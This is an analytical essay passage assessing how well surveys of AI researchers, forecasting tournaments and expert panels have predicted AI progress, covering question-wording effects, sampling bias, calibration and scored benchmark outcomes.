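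Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should do so now, so repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign that people are reacting too slowly to the evidence. These revisions are weak evidence that the current forecast date is still too late, because there have been few of them, the respondents change from survey to survey, and the two large revisions may both be responses to the same advance in language models.

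The shift is also easy to count twice. A forecaster who has already moved to earlier dates because of ChatGPT and its successors learns little from hearing that researchers did the same, unless the researchers know something about those systems that the forecaster doesn't.

### Wording that moves the answer by decades

In every survey, people asked how likely a milestone is by a given year imply later dates than people asked for the year when it reaches a given probability. In 2023, the combined date for the tasks question was 17 years away in the group that gave years and 34 in the group that gave probabilities. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the groups at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

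Adamczewski's figures for the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, show the same effect. These are the median replies in 2023.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

On the tasks question, when researchers were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the typical answer was 20. Researchers who were instead asked for the probability within a given number of years typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

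The gap between the predicted dates for tasks and occupations is even larger, and harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The predicted date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was later in every survey, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

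Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to differences between the questions. Before the occupations question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having a hard-to-automate job in mind may well lead people to give later dates. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

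Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would get there in 19 years. This is close to the answer for tasks and far from the answer for occupations, although it concerns separate areas of AI rather than all human work.

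Adamczewski found that people report the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. In the latest survey, the same respondents' answers give 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, so both skeptics and people who expect fast progress can quote a date that supports their view. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103 for the 2023 survey. This prevents selective quotation, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one researchers would keep if they saw both.

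The same problem can arise between two people. If Anna says "even odds in 17 years" and Ben says "about 30% in 20 years", they may hold the same view but have answered different questions, Anna giving a date for a set probability and Ben a probability for a set date. Anyone comparing their forecasts should ask each of them both questions before concluding that they disagree.

### Who answers, and how carefully

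Between 79% and 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who are unworried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but they can still produce a biased sample. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

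AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives better reasons to think the bias is modest. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when they saw what the questions were about. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample.

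The remaining bias probably makes the dates later than a fuller survey would have produced, though the missing people aren't necessarily right. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This gap may have grown since, because leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies, and cites a separate panel in which the median expert expected much less progress than the companies' heads did. People in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were also somewhat less likely to respond.

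Respondents also have little reason to be careful. In 2023 AI Impacts offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, however careful their forecasts were. Their answers are anonymous, so a bad forecast doesn't hurt their reputations. The survey also doesn't use a scoring rule like the Brier score or the log score, which would penalize them for misstating their beliefs.

Many respondents have little practice with probabilities either. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 people (7%) gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely to be reached when given more time. That is impossible, because anything feasible within ten years is also feasible within twenty. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but they would not have noticed subtler confusions.

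These surveys are good evidence of how much informed opinion varies and which way it is shifting, but they can't show that the median forecast is accurate. The average of many rough guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses, but only if their errors partly cancel. AI researchers' errors may not, because they read the same papers and can be surprised by the same systems. The only direct way to check the forecasts is to compare them with what happened.

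### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also include narrower milestones, 39 of them in 2023, and some now have known outcomes.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | about 2022 | Not met by then |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm, from a specification and examples | 2016 | about 2024 | Met by 2022 |
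| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | about 2026 | Met by early 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | Met by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | Met by October 2026 |

According to a 2023 review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers' 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall. Progress was slower than they had expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming.

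The 2022 survey's forecasts were worse, even though its respondents were much closer to the events. They answered in the summer, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and thought AI was still years away from writing the history essay and from answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert with access to the web. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 met both milestones within months.

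The largest known miss is in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the 2054 forecast with AI's results in 2026. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September, the same month AI Impacts published the forecast, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the yearly chance of such a result is constant, a 50% chance within 29 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 22 months. The survey's combined curve may have implied a higher chance, since some respondents expected the result early, but it came much sooner than the typical respondent expected.

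Researchers also got the order of milestones wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or routinely prove publishable theorems. The mathematics took far less than 20 years.

Forecasts about software look better. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can already do both. These early arrivals count little against the forecasts, because about half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates.

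The score is less certain than it looks in the table, partly because the surveys count a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Nobody observes that date directly. A public demonstration shows only that the milestone was feasible by then, so researchers who gave dates that were too late may have missed by more than it appears. A robot that could fold laundry at a shop worker's pace may also have been feasible before anyone chose to build it.

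The surveys still include tasks that AI may already have mastered. The fitted curves start at the survey date, so even a task AI can already do gets a future date. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. Some of those dates may have moved only because the curves started later, so the shift is not clear evidence that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic.

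A more serious problem is that it takes longer to find out that a predicted date was too early than that it was too late. In late 2026, a milestone with a 50% date of 2035 can be scored only if it has already happened, which means the predicted date was too late. If the date was too early, nobody will know until after 2035. Old predictions of human-level AI have the reverse problem, because only the forecasts that were too early have failed so far. A list of resolved milestones from the 2023 and 2024 surveys will therefore exaggerate how often researchers underestimate AI progress. The 2016 survey is a fairer test because more of its dates have passed. Its respondents predicted dates that were too late for language and too early for robots.

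## Forecasting tournaments with scored questions

Unlike people who answer surveys of AI researchers, entrants in a forecasting tournament know that the organisers will grade their predictions, often with prize money at stake. Three tournaments have produced scored forecasts of AI progress, almost all made before 2023. Professional forecasters entered one, an online crowd entered another, and the most recent brought together superforecasters and subject experts.

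### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. Planned Obsolescence notes that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best model of early 2021 scored about 7%. The first forecasts were for 30 June 2022.

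| Benchmark | Skill tested | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH by mid-2022. They expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, a forecast Steinhardt considered surprisingly bold, but a model reached that score roughly three years early. Progress on the image benchmark was slower than the forecasters expected.

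The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four outcomes were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. Part of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, and from the small prizes, about $80 per entrant for each benchmark. Neither explanation applies to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using a tool without the limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

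Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50% on the day the forecasting question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. MMLU is better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, because no such coincidence affected it.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU score again fell far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU in mid-2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths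 of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Two questions cannot establish anyone's calibration, and these two were not independent, because both scores relied on GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless cite this round as evidence that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but the contest's rules excluded it because of its training data. Under looser rules, Steinhardt would probably have underestimated progress on both benchmarks.

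His written reasoning is better evidence of skill than the two percentiles, because a lucky guess at a score would not usually come with a mostly correct account of how AI would reach it. Before the results came out, he listed the improvements he expected and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, and on MMLU he was right that the gains would come mainly from larger general-purpose models. His main mistake was forgetting that larger models would also train on more data.

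After the first round, Steinhardt suspected, based on his own expectations and conversations with colleagues, that machine-learning researchers were even further off than the professional forecasters. He became more optimistic about the researchers after seeing formal forecasts from some of them. He suggests that people are more careful when they write down a number for a small reward than in casual conversation. If he is right, a remark in an interview is a poor guide to what a skeptic or an enthusiast would forecast under a scoring rule.

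### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered only a few benchmarks. Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader tournament in 2019, with questions about benchmarks, computing power, research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Forecasters predicted outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead.

In this tournament, Prieto found that forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and research papers. Forecasters also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain. Prieto doubts that these results support skeptics who expect AI to do better on tests than in the real world, because several of the non-benchmark measures have little to do with AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the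 leading machines had none of the graphics chips that AI systems use. Counts of new papers over six months may mainly reflect the dates of conferences.

Some of the benchmark misses happened because forecasters gave too little weight to the long-term trend. On a test of labelling the parts of an image, they moved their forecasts toward the current record as months passed without a new one. Their final forecast was about 59%, and the result was 60.5%. That was at the 95th percentile of the crowd's forecast, but it would not have surprised anyone who had looked at the trend over several years.

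The tournament used a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored above zero. Metaculus examined all its AI questions and found that the crowd clearly beat simple baselines. Both findings can be true, since a crowd can do better than chance across the site but only narrowly better in one tournament.

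An earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament, entered by some of the site's top forecasters and by AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on 11 such questions and showed no bias. That doesn't prove its entrants were more skilled, because the questions were different.

Prieto also found that forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and that the crowd's forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which may be past the point where additional people help.

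### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Metaculus tournament measured one crowd, so it can't show whether subject knowledge or general forecasting skill is more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post the institute co-wrote, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.)

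Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. For questions too far in the future to score, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Participants mostly failed to persuade each other, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, but their forecasts could still be scored.

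Of the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, four concerned major AI results. Three were about the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. This was also the subject of a public bet, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

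| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were well below that, and the superforecasters' were the lower of the two.

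The Olympiad question makes both groups look somewhat worse than they should. Forecasters had to give a date, as with the survey milestones, so the organisers could score the question by 2025 only because AI had won by then. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. On those three, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so the pattern remains.

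How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes in the table are. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four followed from one unexpected advance in language models, the evidence would be closer to a single ratio of about 2.5. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since two of the outcomes are mathematics results and all four depend on general progress in language models.

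Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from knowing about recent results. Minerva appeared while participants were preparing their first forecasts. The superforecasters' initial forecast gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecast later in the tournament. Steinhardt suggests that some of them may have run out of time, and that experts may have done better simply because they already knew about Minerva. A superforecaster could remove that advantage by spending an hour reading recent papers.

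Both groups also struggled to predict spending. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leak cited in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The experts' median was $65 million, which would be accurate only if no model trained by the end of 2024 cost much more than GPT-4. For 2030, the two groups expected the most expensive run to cost only $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion.

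### The other resolved questions

The experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap ten times as large.

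The experts' results on climate technology help explain the tie. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Two fields are too few to tell whether AI experts understood something that superforecasters missed, or whether specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to advance quickly. If the second explanation is right, we should not expect AI experts' greater optimism to keep making their forecasts more accurate.

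The organisers also compared people with two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay at its latest value and the other extending its recent trend. Individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules suit such questions. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a disaster that doesn't occur gets a Brier score of 0.01, while the no-change rule gets 0, the best possible score.

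Predicting that nothing will change can still be a poor forecast for AI. In October 2022, that rule would have predicted a score of 50% on MATH, and AI beat that within a year. The trend rule is harder to apply to MATH, because the record jumped from 7% to 50% in one step. A line fitted before the jump would be nearly flat, and a line fitted across it would soon reach 100%. A forecaster could do well across the 38 questions by expecting little change everywhere, but would be badly wrong about AI. Anyone who cites a good general record as a reason to trust a skeptic about AI should check how much of that record came from questions on which nothing happened.

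Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which puts it at roughly the 84th percentile of participants. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the rule of no change, but they did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median could not correct the AI forecasts, because most people in both groups expected too little progress.

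### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. If the more accurate participants had leaned toward one of these views, that would have been a reason to favour it, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant.

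This doesn't rule out a modest link between skill and views on AI risk. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between participants' scores was luck, which weakens the observed correlation. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and the true correlation between that skill and people's views were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2), too small to distinguish reliably from zero among 169 people.

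There may also have been little disagreement for the short-run questions to measure. According to the organisers, the groups barely differed in the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores they expected by 2030. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, suggests that they disagreed about what such scores mean, with some reading them as signs of growing general intelligence and others as the product of training on narrow tasks. Forecasters who expect similar scores will earn similar marks on benchmark questions, even if they disagree widely about extinction.

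The questions due in 2030 test the real disagreement more directly. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave it a 99% chance and the experts 91%. The groups also predicted when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, which include playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' 90% interval begins in 2035 and the experts' in 2029, so a pass between those dates would fall outside only the superforecasters' interval.

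### Participants' criticisms

Some of the strongest doubts about the tournament come from its participants. In an account quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, McCluskey recalls meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He believed the organisers had chosen experts for their respectable publications on a relevant risk. A participant with the opposite view of AI risk complained that most of those worried about it understood machine learning only superficially.

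If these impressions are accurate, we can learn little from the comparison about the researchers who build AI systems, because it compares superforecasters with people who had studied AI's dangers, and neither group necessarily knew much about how models were improving. Few experts answered the long-run AI questions. Hadshar reports that five AI experts gave forecasts for Bostrom's verdict and nine for the set of tests. With only five forecasts, one person changing an answer could move the median.

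The experts were also an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading danger, and people in it often already expected rapid AI progress. The experts' better forecasts may therefore be evidence for the movement's view of AI more than for the value of specialist knowledge.

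Other complaints were about effort. Participants described hasty notes, waits of more than a week for replies and teammates who were little more than anonymous usernames. One said that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes. McCluskey thought the 59 questions open to discussion spread people's attention too thinly. Some answers were absurd, such as a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live, or a higher probability that an event would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

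Careless answers make individuals look less accurate, so simple rules may have beaten them partly because some people weren't trying. But a few absurd numbers hardly move a median, and random carelessness wouldn't explain why both groups underestimated progress on all four AI outcomes. Different forecasters in Steinhardt's contests also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, so this underestimation is better supported than any ranking of experts against superforecasters.

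McCluskey more specifically blames the superforecasters' error on many of them suspecting that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. They were using the history of failed predictions as a base rate, and it was a poor guide on these four questions. He could not get them to look closely enough at the new evidence to see why he disagreed. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, rejects low engagement as an explanation for disagreements about AI risk. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he pointed to a later project in which people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged. His example answers McCluskey's complaint about persuasion, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters made their 2022 benchmark forecasts carefully.

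The superforecasters' long-run answers give another reason for caution. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a median 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the same growth. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. This suggests that their care with probabilities did not fully carry over to distant questions about AI.

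All the tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which came out a month after participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers.

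## Expert panels and yearly surveys since 2025

Almost all the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT. Two newer projects have collected forecasts from people who had already seen what large language models can do. The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey that anyone can enter, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of invited experts every month.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 responded, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results and reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

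Five of the questions were about benchmarks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The model sharply raised the record scores on two of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
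| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, where they underestimated progress. Some assumed the tasks would stay hard and didn't look at the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publicising a high score that might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified because companies were working hard to beat it, and they expected it to be nearly solved within the year.

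Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, while the median forecast implied a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure.

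Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

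About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, compared with 73% for public opinion and 58% for revenue. But each question has only one outcome, so these hundreds of intervals provide at most seven independent tests of calibration.

### Why the benchmark forecasts were closer

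In the tournament that ended in October 2022, both superforecasters and experts expected much lower benchmark scores than AI achieved. The AI Digest respondents had an easier task because they were looking only about a year ahead and many had already seen o3's results. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 came out was about 30% below the eventual score, while the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because these opposite errors cancelled out.

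Other forecasters overreacted more to o3. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from a group of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, but the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's own analyst had expected a score clearly above 50%.

The AI Digest respondents were also unusually open to the idea that AI would advance quickly, whereas many of the 2022 superforecasters had suspected hype. But within the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected it later, a difference that chance could easily explain. As in the 2022 tournament, people who expect similar scores can still disagree about what the scores mean.

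A 2026 edition of the survey is under way, and AI Digest can't score all of it until the year ends.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Unlike AI Digest, the institute chose whom to invite. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered at least in part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

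Each survey has five or six questions with written rules for deciding the outcome. To forecast a quantity, panellists usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and explain their reasoning. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and adds prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

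Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's recruiting lists took part. People connected to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, and employees of top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences the institute didn't measure, such as how interested people were in the subject.

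The experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. So if someone at an AI company and an economist disagree, their jobs probably explain little of the gap between their forecasts.

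### Disagreement and uncertainty

Because panellists give ranges, Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between people from the uncertainty each person feels. They combined everyone's distributions into one and split its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's average forecasts

Suppose Anna expects AI to assist with 30% of work hours in 2030 and Ben expects 10%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast then has a variance of 100. Their expectations are each 10 points from the midpoint of 20%, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100. The combined forecast has a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. If Anna and Ben agreed on 20% but were each still as uncertain, the standard deviation would fall only to 10 points.

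The real panel is close to this example. Across all the questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If discussion ended all disagreement, about 70% of the spread, measured as a standard deviation, would remain.

### The scenario question and its correction

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one prominent result from the panel's first survey. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into months or weeks. The panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported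 as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. He would answer 25% even though he gives rapid progress no chance. An expected vote share equals a probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous. The blogger titotal took up the objection, and the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

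The slow scenario includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that can make coffee in a home. It was the lowest option, so a panellist who predicted that many people would choose "slow" may have expected less progress than the scenario describes.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, makes a similar complaint about a later survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argues that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

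### AGI dates in 2026

In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that a panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so it is not the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not. Including that chance, their figures imply about a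 40% probability by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. That is later than the 2042 date in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though that survey's definition also covers physical work.

The title refers to revised forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute does not compare these AGI dates with earlier ones from the panel. Importance was rated on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people moved by less than one level, while 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

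The superforecasters had started lower and moved further, so by 2026 the two groups had nearly the same view. This is some evidence that both were responding to the same events, but it doesn't show whether they moved far enough. Their shorter-term forecasts are more useful for judging that.

### Scores so far

The institute does not appear to have published overall accuracy scores for the panel yet. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

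| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
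| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Experts 10% | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

The forecasts were too low in almost every row of the table, but only two of these questions had reached their deadlines when Todd wrote. The others could be scored early because AI had already reached or approached the forecast. As with the survey milestones, scoring early reveals only the forecasts that were too low, so the table makes the panel's record look more one-sided than it is. The errors were smaller on the two questions with 2025 deadlines, which are a fairer test. The FrontierMath result was just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%.

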